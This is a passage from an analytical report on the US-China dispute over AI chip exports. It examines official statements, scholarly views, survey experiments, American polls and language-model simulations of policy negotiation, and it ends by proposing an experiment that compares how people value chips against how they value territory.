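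In April 2016, years before the chip controls, Xi Jinping warned that relying on foreigners for core technology was like building a house on someone else's foundations. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) describes this image as the motto of China's effort to remove its weak points. According to Tiffert, Xi has also cited Chinese innovation as proof that the country's political system is better than its competitors. A lasting shortage of chips would therefore embarrass Xi and the Communist Party as well as slow China's industries.

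In the dispute about data centres in Malaysia, China's commerce ministry said after the American rule of November 2026 that it might have to defend the country's "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The ministry also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, according to Global Times. On that view, China's autonomy is at stake whenever a third country needs American permission to serve a Chinese customer.

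The wording was harsher than in December 2024, when, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024), the ministry promised only "necessary measures" to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests". In June 2026, when Washington closed another gap in its export controls, the ministry urged it to correct its mistakes but made no threats, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

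China acted more harshly after the milder statement. It banned mineral exports the day after its mild statement of 2024, whereas in 2026 it threatened countermeasures and then extended the suspension of that ban. A government needs threats while it still hopes for a concession, but not once it has decided to retaliate. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to judge the ministry's intentions by its wording. On the same day in November, the foreign ministry still used the milder phrase about rights and interests.

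### What Chinese scholars disagree about

Chinese scholars differ over why Washington restricts chip exports. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing, cited by Duchâtel and colleagues, think the United States uses export controls to suppress competitors and consolidate its technological hegemony. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blames politics within Washington for the 2026 rule. China can expect restrictions whoever is in office if the Renmin researchers are right, but if Chen is, Beijing might stop some of them by building ties with Trump and the officials who agree with Lutnick.

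They also differ over how much China can achieve by pushing back. Jin Canrong, also at Renmin, says that Trump "bullies the weak and fears the strong" and that China now has leverage of its own, such as rare earths. Li Yan, who works at a think tank of China's Ministry of State Security, puts more weight on endurance. She expects a long, high-pressure contest and warns against "any illusions". According to a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year but said such meetings would not change America's decision to compete.

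None of these scholars expects the rivalry to end soon. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what Chinese experts believe than it would be in a country with a free press. Duchâtel and colleagues point out that China tightly controls communication with foreigners and that doubts are supposed to stay hidden.

### What host countries say they could lose

Countries that host or buy American chips rarely describe the dispute as a power struggle. The table sorts some of their official statements by the main stake each implies.

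| Government | Statement | Main stake |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2024 | Recognises only United Nations sanctions | Autonomy |
| Malaysia, November 2026 | Will comply with the chip rule, and wants clarity for 117 approved data centre projects | Growth |
| European Union, January 2025 | Is an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk | Growth and status |
| United Arab Emirates, national AI strategy | Aims to be a world leader in AI by 2031 | Status |
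| United Arab Emirates, November 2026 | Protection must extend to substations and subsea cables | Security |

The Malaysian statements come from different disputes, the first of them over Iran, but they still suggest that a government's talk of autonomy depends on what it stands to lose. Refusing to enforce American sanctions on Iran did not threaten Malaysia's supply of advanced chips, but refusing to enforce the chip rule would have.

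The European commissioners who objected to the AI Diffusion Rule were writing for an American audience, so they stressed what the United States would gain from selling to Europe. When Emmanuel Macron promised more money for French AI after the cut-off of Anthropic's models, he was also speaking to French voters. Europe might have the same interests in both cases, but the commissioners' statement sounds like a plea for trade and Macron's sounds like a call for independence.

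### Words and costly acts

A minister gives up very little by making a statement. When a government spends money, forgoes sales or angers an ally, that is better evidence of what it values, although it may have several motives for doing so.

China has spent heavily on technological independence. Tiffert cites OECD figures showing that from 2014 to 2018 subsidies equalled 40% of revenue at the chipmaker SMIC, compared with about 3% at TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Most of that money was spent before the American chip controls, which supports the claim that Beijing already feared dependence. In November 2025 China told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign components. Leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong was another costly choice.

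Chinese local governments were less willing to make economic sacrifices for independence. Tiffert describes how they commonly chose foreign companies with better technology over domestic chip firms, because they wanted safer investments and higher returns. China was no more united on this trade-off than Washington was on how much to give up for security.

American actions are harder to interpret. The chip controls reduced Nvidia's sales, and Congress approved $52 billion in the CHIPS Act to make more chips at home. But in 2025 the government let Nvidia sell H20s to China for a share of the revenue. Officials may have seen little danger in those sales, or they may have seen real danger and judged it worth accepting in return for rare-earth magnets, which Lutnick said were part of the deal.

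American officials also say that export controls are not negotiable. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions while China keeps exporting critical minerals. Officials have a reason to deny such a bargain even if it exists, since admitting it would invite China to ask for more and give critics in Congress grounds to attack them.

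### Who claims the higher stakes

American and Chinese texts give little support to the idea that the weaker side sees more at stake. Both governments describe nearly the largest stakes they can, so their statements cannot show which cares more. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (2021), Sullivan said he was "not sure" the stakes of the technology rivalry "could be higher". Trump's claim that the winner of superintelligence simply "wins" is at least as strong as anything the Chinese ministries said in November 2026.

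China's actions fit the idea better. It has put up with worse chips for the sake of independence, while the United States has relaxed and tightened its controls within a single presidency. But China's steadiness does not prove that it has a lot at stake. Xi faces no election or hostile legislature, so he can keep to an expensive policy more easily than an American president who cares just as much.

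In its dispute with Malaysia, the United States, the stronger state, describes the stakes in more serious terms. American officials write about national security, while Malaysian ministers write about compliance and investment. Malaysia may still have more to lose, because so much of its new investment goes into data centres. A dependent government also has good reason to sound calm, since an angry statement could frighten investors and annoy the officials who decide on its licences.

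### Who watches more closely

Malaysia gave the American rule more attention than it got from Washington, at least in public. Its ministers spoke about the rule repeatedly within weeks, while the rule treated Malaysia as one of five places from which chips might reach China. But this attention came late, after Washington had been warning about diversion for over a year, and the Malaysian government still did not know who was importing the chips.

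The United States and China differ mainly in how closely their leaders follow the dispute. Officials in Washington study China closely, and the 2022 rule cites Chinese nuclear forces, supercomputers and particular companies on the Entity List. Trump seems to follow the details less. Hours after his officials had acted, he said he would "make a decision" on the dispute, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división*. He may not have known how far the decision had gone, or he may have wanted Xi to think it was still open.

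Counting public statements would be a poor way to compare how much governments care about chip policy. China's foreign ministry answers questions at regular briefings, so it comments on almost every American measure, whether or not senior officials care about it. Researchers could make a better comparison by looking at how many staff each government assigned to chip policy before a dispute became news, or how often the subject came up in cabinet meetings, but governments rarely publish such records.

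### Defence that looks like dominance

The texts better support the idea that each side sees the other's defence as a bid for dominance. Washington said in 2022 it was restricting chips to protect itself from Chinese weapons, but the Renmin researchers saw an attempt to preserve American hegemony. China says it wants security and development, but Sullivan saw a competitor "determined to overtake" American leadership. The Los Angeles Times reports that China claims to want specialised AI for its industries rather than an all-powerful superintelligence, while American officials speak of China's ambition to dominate the field.

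These readings have some basis, however. The Renmin analysis appeared in May 2025, two months before the White House published a plan that called for "unchallenged" dominance. China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Duchâtel and colleagues report that its targets for the next five-year plan include half of the world's capacity for making older kinds of chips. Each government has defensive reasons for its policy but also wants to be ahead, so neither could credibly promise that its aims are purely defensive.

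Washington and Beijing also have similar fears. One of Sullivan's worries in 2021 was that competitors might dominate critical supply chains and use them for coercion, which is very close to what Chinese officials mean by being "seized by the throat". Each government wants to make more of what it now buys from the other, which can add to the cycle of worsening expectations that Copeland described. A guarantee of supply would directly address the fear of coercion, but Beijing would have to believe that the next American president would honour it, and Washington would have to believe that China would keep supplying rare earths.

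## Surveys, experiments and simulated negotiations

Governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much they have at stake, so researchers also study people who are not bargaining for a state. In a survey experiment, they give information to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with those of a group that did not receive the information. The two groups are alike on average, so a large difference probably comes from the information. Most of these experiments concern tariffs or trade in general, and their results apply to AI chips only by analogy.

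### Chinese reactions to American restrictions

For *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three online surveys in China, each with about 3,000 people. They asked respondents what China should do with its trade policy, on a scale from 0 (raise barriers a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some respondents first read a reminder that the United States had increased trade barriers that year.

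| Survey | Average without the reminder | Change with the reminder | Wanted higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

Real events seem to have mattered more than the reminder. Support for open trade was about two points lower in the second survey than in the first, roughly three times the reminder's effect. Between the two surveys, the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List. The surveys reached different people and don't show how much of the fall came from Huawei's listing.

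In the second survey, one group read that Washington had raised tariffs on China more than on any other country, and another read about tariffs on all of America's main trading partners. The groups averaged 3.50 and 3.64 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If people react to chip rules in the same way, Washington would gain little goodwill in China by writing a rule that covers many countries.

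The reminder turned people against trade in general. In the third survey, it lowered support for trade with the United States by 0.17 points, which explains about 9% of the fall in support for open trade. Steinberg and Tan infer that people who feel badly treated by one country become less willing to cooperate with others. But support for trade with the United States was already only 2.6 out of 10 without the reminder, so it had little room to fall. The order of the questions may also have hidden some of the desire to retaliate against the United States, though Steinberg and Tan calculate that this desire would still explain less than 40% of the effect.

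The first two surveys included a similar experiment on high technology, which is closer to the chip dispute. People who read about American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign technology firms. Such attitudes would make it easier for Beijing to keep H200s out and tell state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, because the public might accept some sacrifice for self-reliance. However, both surveys took place three years before the chip controls of October 2022.

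State propaganda could explain some of the answers, although the reminder had similar effects at times when the People's Daily covered trade very differently, and people who followed the news closely reacted more strongly in only one of the tests. The respondents were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen, but age, income and education made little difference to how they reacted.

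To test whether only a rival's public reacts this way, Steinberg and Tan used a survey of 1,216 people in Argentina in December 2019, days after Trump announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium. Among respondents reminded of the tariffs, the share who wanted freer trade was 7.6 percentage points lower than among those who were not. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 13 points. The public of a much weaker, non-rival state can therefore resent American restrictions too, though its government may still comply, as Malaysia's did with the American chip rule.

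Sharing personal data requires a sacrifice that telling a survey one wants higher tariffs does not. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded Chinese internet users of either AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education.

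Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason. The reminders also made people more likely to see data as important to Chinese AI companies, so some respondents may simply have learned that their data was useful. The experiment measured what people said they would share, and they might be more careful when filling in a real form.

### When Americans see trade as a security matter

In experiments in the United States and India, Carnegie and Gaikwad found that people strongly prefer trading with allies to trading with adversaries, partly because they fear that trade will strengthen an adversary's military. This fear applies more to AI chips than to most goods, since the American government cites their military uses as its reason for restricting them.

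People who fear a conflict may also want more trade, hoping it will keep the peace. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,016 Americans and another 1,015 people recruited online. He asked the online group whether their views of the 2018 tariffs on China had changed. Those who thought the two countries had entered "a new Cold War" had become less supportive of the tariffs, by about 15% in his estimate. They were also more likely to say that the main purpose of trade with China should be to pressure or contain it.

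Bulman did not randomly assign people's beliefs about a Cold War, so something else about those respondents may explain their views on tariffs. They also had to remember what they had thought more than three years earlier. He did randomly assign some people to read a short text saying that countries that trade more are less likely to go to war, which made them more likely to agree that trade with China reduces the risk of conflict. People who already believed there was a Cold War agreed more often to begin with, and the text had less effect on them.

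American opinion during the Cold War followed a similar pattern. Bulman notes that Americans favoured more trade with the Soviet Union by two to one in the 1950s and by six to one in the 1970s. People can favour more trade with a rival and still oppose selling it particular technologies.

*When is international trade a security threat?* (Park and Kinne, 2026) tested what leads Americans to see trade as a threat to national security. It described imaginary trading partners and varied the gaps in military and economic strength, the partner's support for American foreign policy, and the effects of trade on the American economy and on individuals. Telling people that trade harmed the economy as a whole had the strongest effect. Changes in relative power mattered less, which fits poorly with the idea that people mainly fear a rival catching up.

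The result also suggests that many people do not separate economic losses from security threats. A politician could therefore win support for chip controls by talking about lost factories, and Nvidia could cite lost sales to oppose them.

Schweinberger (2022) compared the Chinese and American publics in parallel experiments and concluded that people in a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation with a rising one. She attributes this to worries that the other side gains more. Her conclusion fits the American reluctance to sell chips, but she could not randomly assign people to a rising or a declining country. The United States and China also differ in wealth, political system and news media, and any of these could affect the answers.

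### Two American polls on chip exports

American Compass (2026), a think tank that calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May. The survey first asked whether the United States should sell AI chips to China, then offered the compromise of selling chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones". In the combined results, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales, 33% would sell only less advanced chips and 9% would sell the best. Support for a full ban was 67% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats.

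The wording may have helped the case for a ban, because only opponents of sales got to answer the other side's argument. Supporters argued that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market. Opponents argued for keeping the largest possible lead and added that China would never let an American company control its market.

The same people were much less hostile to trade as a whole. They wanted Trump, by 66% to 12%, to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation rather than take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Most seem to regard advanced chips as an exception to a trading relationship they want to keep.

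In the same poll, American Compass asked respondents who opposed at least some sales to choose the best argument for restrictions. Among those who wanted a full ban, 44% chose the danger of an authoritarian government having powerful AI. Only 17% chose the race for AI leadership, although dominance is central to the White House's AI plan.

On 18 June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills in Congress. The institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions, which are shortened here.

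| Bill | Description given to voters | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Chip exporters must add checks and report signs of diversion | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| Match Act | Companies in allied countries must follow American rules on chipmaking equipment for China | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| AI Overwatch Act | Congress gets stronger oversight of chip exports to "countries of concern" | 66% | 13% | 21% |

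None of these descriptions includes a drawback of the bill or an argument against it. Voters might have answered differently if they had read that Dutch and Japanese companies could lose sales, or that China could cut off minerals in response.

The institute also asked whether advanced chip policy should prioritize "restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security" or helping American companies sell more. Voters chose restrictions by 64% to 25%. But "when needed" limits that option to necessary restrictions, and the main dispute is over whether the restrictions are necessary. Even someone who opposes restricting the H20, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, could choose it.

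Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, concludes in the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) that voters "support smart export controls". Both polls' sponsors favour tighter controls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two neutral organisations. The polls still make it unlikely that most American voters want to sell China the best chips, but they do not show how much voters would pay to stop such sales.

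### Britain, Taiwan and Israel

Countries caught between the United States and China may care about who supplies a technology as well as what it costs. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), an Oxford dissertation, examines how people in Britain choose between technologies during the competition between the two powers. It finds that they prefer suppliers in friendly countries, a logic known as "friendshoring".

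This preference gives the United States an advantage that chip counts don't measure. A British government might find it harder to turn to Huawei, for political reasons, than it would if only price and performance mattered. The preference could weaken if Washington treated its allies as security risks, or again cut them off from a model, as it did in June 2026.

Singer studied the "silicon shield" of chip factories in Taiwan and found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. Pressure meant to make Taiwan give up its lead could therefore strengthen public support for keeping it. Taiwan is unusual because it is militarily much weaker than China but controls the most important stage of chip production. Malaysians might be less willing to make sacrifices for data centres that foreign companies own and could move elsewhere.

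He also found that Israelis still responded hawkishly to attacks after the Iron Dome missile defence system began protecting them from most of the physical damage. If people elsewhere react the same way, better air defences around a data centre would reduce the damage from drones without removing public pressure to retaliate. The Emirates have a very different political system from Israel's, so the comparison is probably more useful for an attack on a data centre in the United States.

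### Language models in the place of governments

Some researchers now use language models to simulate political decisions. Each copy of a model plays a government, company or other organisation, and the copies exchange messages. These simulations are easy to repeat, but a model can write a plausible negotiation that is nothing like what real governments would do. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

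Their own benchmark compares simulations with public records. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and similar documents on AI policy, and human annotators coded the outcomes of 679 cases. The model must predict whether each policy passes, which organisations it affects, and whether it helps or harms them. The records also provide each simulated organisation's history, including votes, lobbying and company filings, so the model does not have to invent a personality for it.

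The main example is the American chip controls of October 2022, which affected chipmakers, foundries, toolmakers in allied countries and governments that the text of the rule did not name. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, foundries and allies revised their supply plans, and China introduced controls of its own. A good simulation should identify these parties from information available before the controls and predict how each would respond.

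Le and colleagues tried several methods. In one, a single model considered all the organisations at once. In another, separate agents each saw only their own information, then chose partners and stated what they offered and wanted in return. A model with additional training on past policies best predicted who would gain or lose. Separate agents did not do better, but their messages show how a coalition might form, and researchers can compare that process with the commitments organisations actually made.

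These coalitions are weak evidence of how willing governments are to cooperate. Each agent is instructed to choose others to persuade or ally with, which may produce more cooperation than real officials would show. A real government can also stay silent, lie about what it needs or wait for an election.

The 2022 controls are also a poor test of prediction. Le and colleagues train on policies from before 2024 and test on later ones, so the controls fall in the training period. A recent model has also probably read about China's response, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that withholding later events from the records they supply does not erase what a model learned in its original training.

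The benchmark scores only whether a policy helps or harms an organisation, but the size of the effect matters more in a dispute between unequal states. The same export rule could harm both Nvidia and a small Malaysian data centre company, but Nvidia would lose some sales while the Malaysian company might close.

### From publics and models to governments

Public opinion has some influence on trade policy even in China. Steinberg and Tan note that Beijing asked for public comments in 2018 on how to answer Trump's tariffs, and later cited public opinion when it defended its retaliation. This does not prove that the public changed the decision, and a government that controls the news can also create the anger it cites.

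American policy differs from what polls show voters want. Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, and five months later a majority of voters told YouGov that they wanted no AI chip sales to China at all. Voters may feel strongly about chips when asked but still choose a president for other reasons. Opinion could matter more once a dispute becomes prominent, as it did during the Megaspeed investigation.

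Officials also know more than the people in these surveys. In Bulman's representative sample, only 47% could identify Xi Jinping as China's leader from a list of names. Few respondents are likely to know how an H20 differs from an H200, so their answers probably reflect general feelings about China. Officials have such feelings too, but they have to consider the specific chip, the buyer and what Beijing might do next.

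Governments are more likely to react in the same direction as the people in these studies than to the same degree. Foreign restrictions made people in both China and Argentina less willing to trade, and leaders have made similar arguments. After the American tariffs of 2018, Xi said that protectionism was forcing China to become self-reliant. But a fall of 0.9 points on a trade scale does not measure how many magnets Beijing would withhold or how much growth it would sacrifice.

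### How to test compute against territory

None of these studies compares the same people's views on a dispute over chips and a dispute over land. A better experiment would randomly assign respondents to one dispute or the other and give the chips and the land the same economic value. It would also vary the opponent's strength and whether the two countries are rivals.

Researchers would then need to separate land from the properties that usually come with it, such as symbolic value and duration. Some respondents could read about an uninhabited strip that their country has leased for three years, and others about land they consider part of their homeland. The chips could come from a foreign supplier or a celebrated national company. If people still defended land more strongly than chips when these properties matched, territory itself would seem to matter. If the difference disappeared, the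 properties would explain most of it.

The survey should measure stakes by what people would give up. Each respondent could choose between accepting a compromise and holding out at a randomly assigned cost. If half the respondents would compromise over chips once holding out cost 1% of their income, but over land only once it cost 4%, the land would be worth about four times as much as the chips to the typical respondent. A scale from 0 to 10 cannot provide this comparison.

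Such a study would have to be large. If about half the respondents choose each answer, researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting that the gap between answers about land and chips is five points wider in a weaker state than in a stronger one, they would need roughly 12,500 people, split into four groups of about 3,100.

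Former officials could take part in a smaller experiment with real negotiations. Pairs would bargain for money over four rounds, with one player much stronger than the other. Either could break off the talks and take a costly gamble that represents conflict. The table lists two objects with about the same total value. The second keeps 40% of its value each round, like the frozen stock of chips in the earlier example.

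| Round | Lasting object | Fading object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 62 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 |

If lasting value makes disputes dangerous, talks should break down more often over the object that keeps its value. But the fading object might cause more conflict in the first round, because it loses most of its value while a player waits. A further version would test the commitment problem by giving whoever held the object a better chance of winning the next gamble.

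The stakes in such a game would still be small, and former officials would not have to answer to voters or generals. Researchers could check the results against real disputes by listing every formal demand for access to chips, including those settled quietly, as Frederick and colleagues did for territory. Language models could help code these cases, and researchers could also record the models' predictions about decisions not yet made. Predicting what China will do when its current suspension of the minerals ban expires would be a fairer test than predicting the controls of 2022, because the outcome cannot be in any model's training data.
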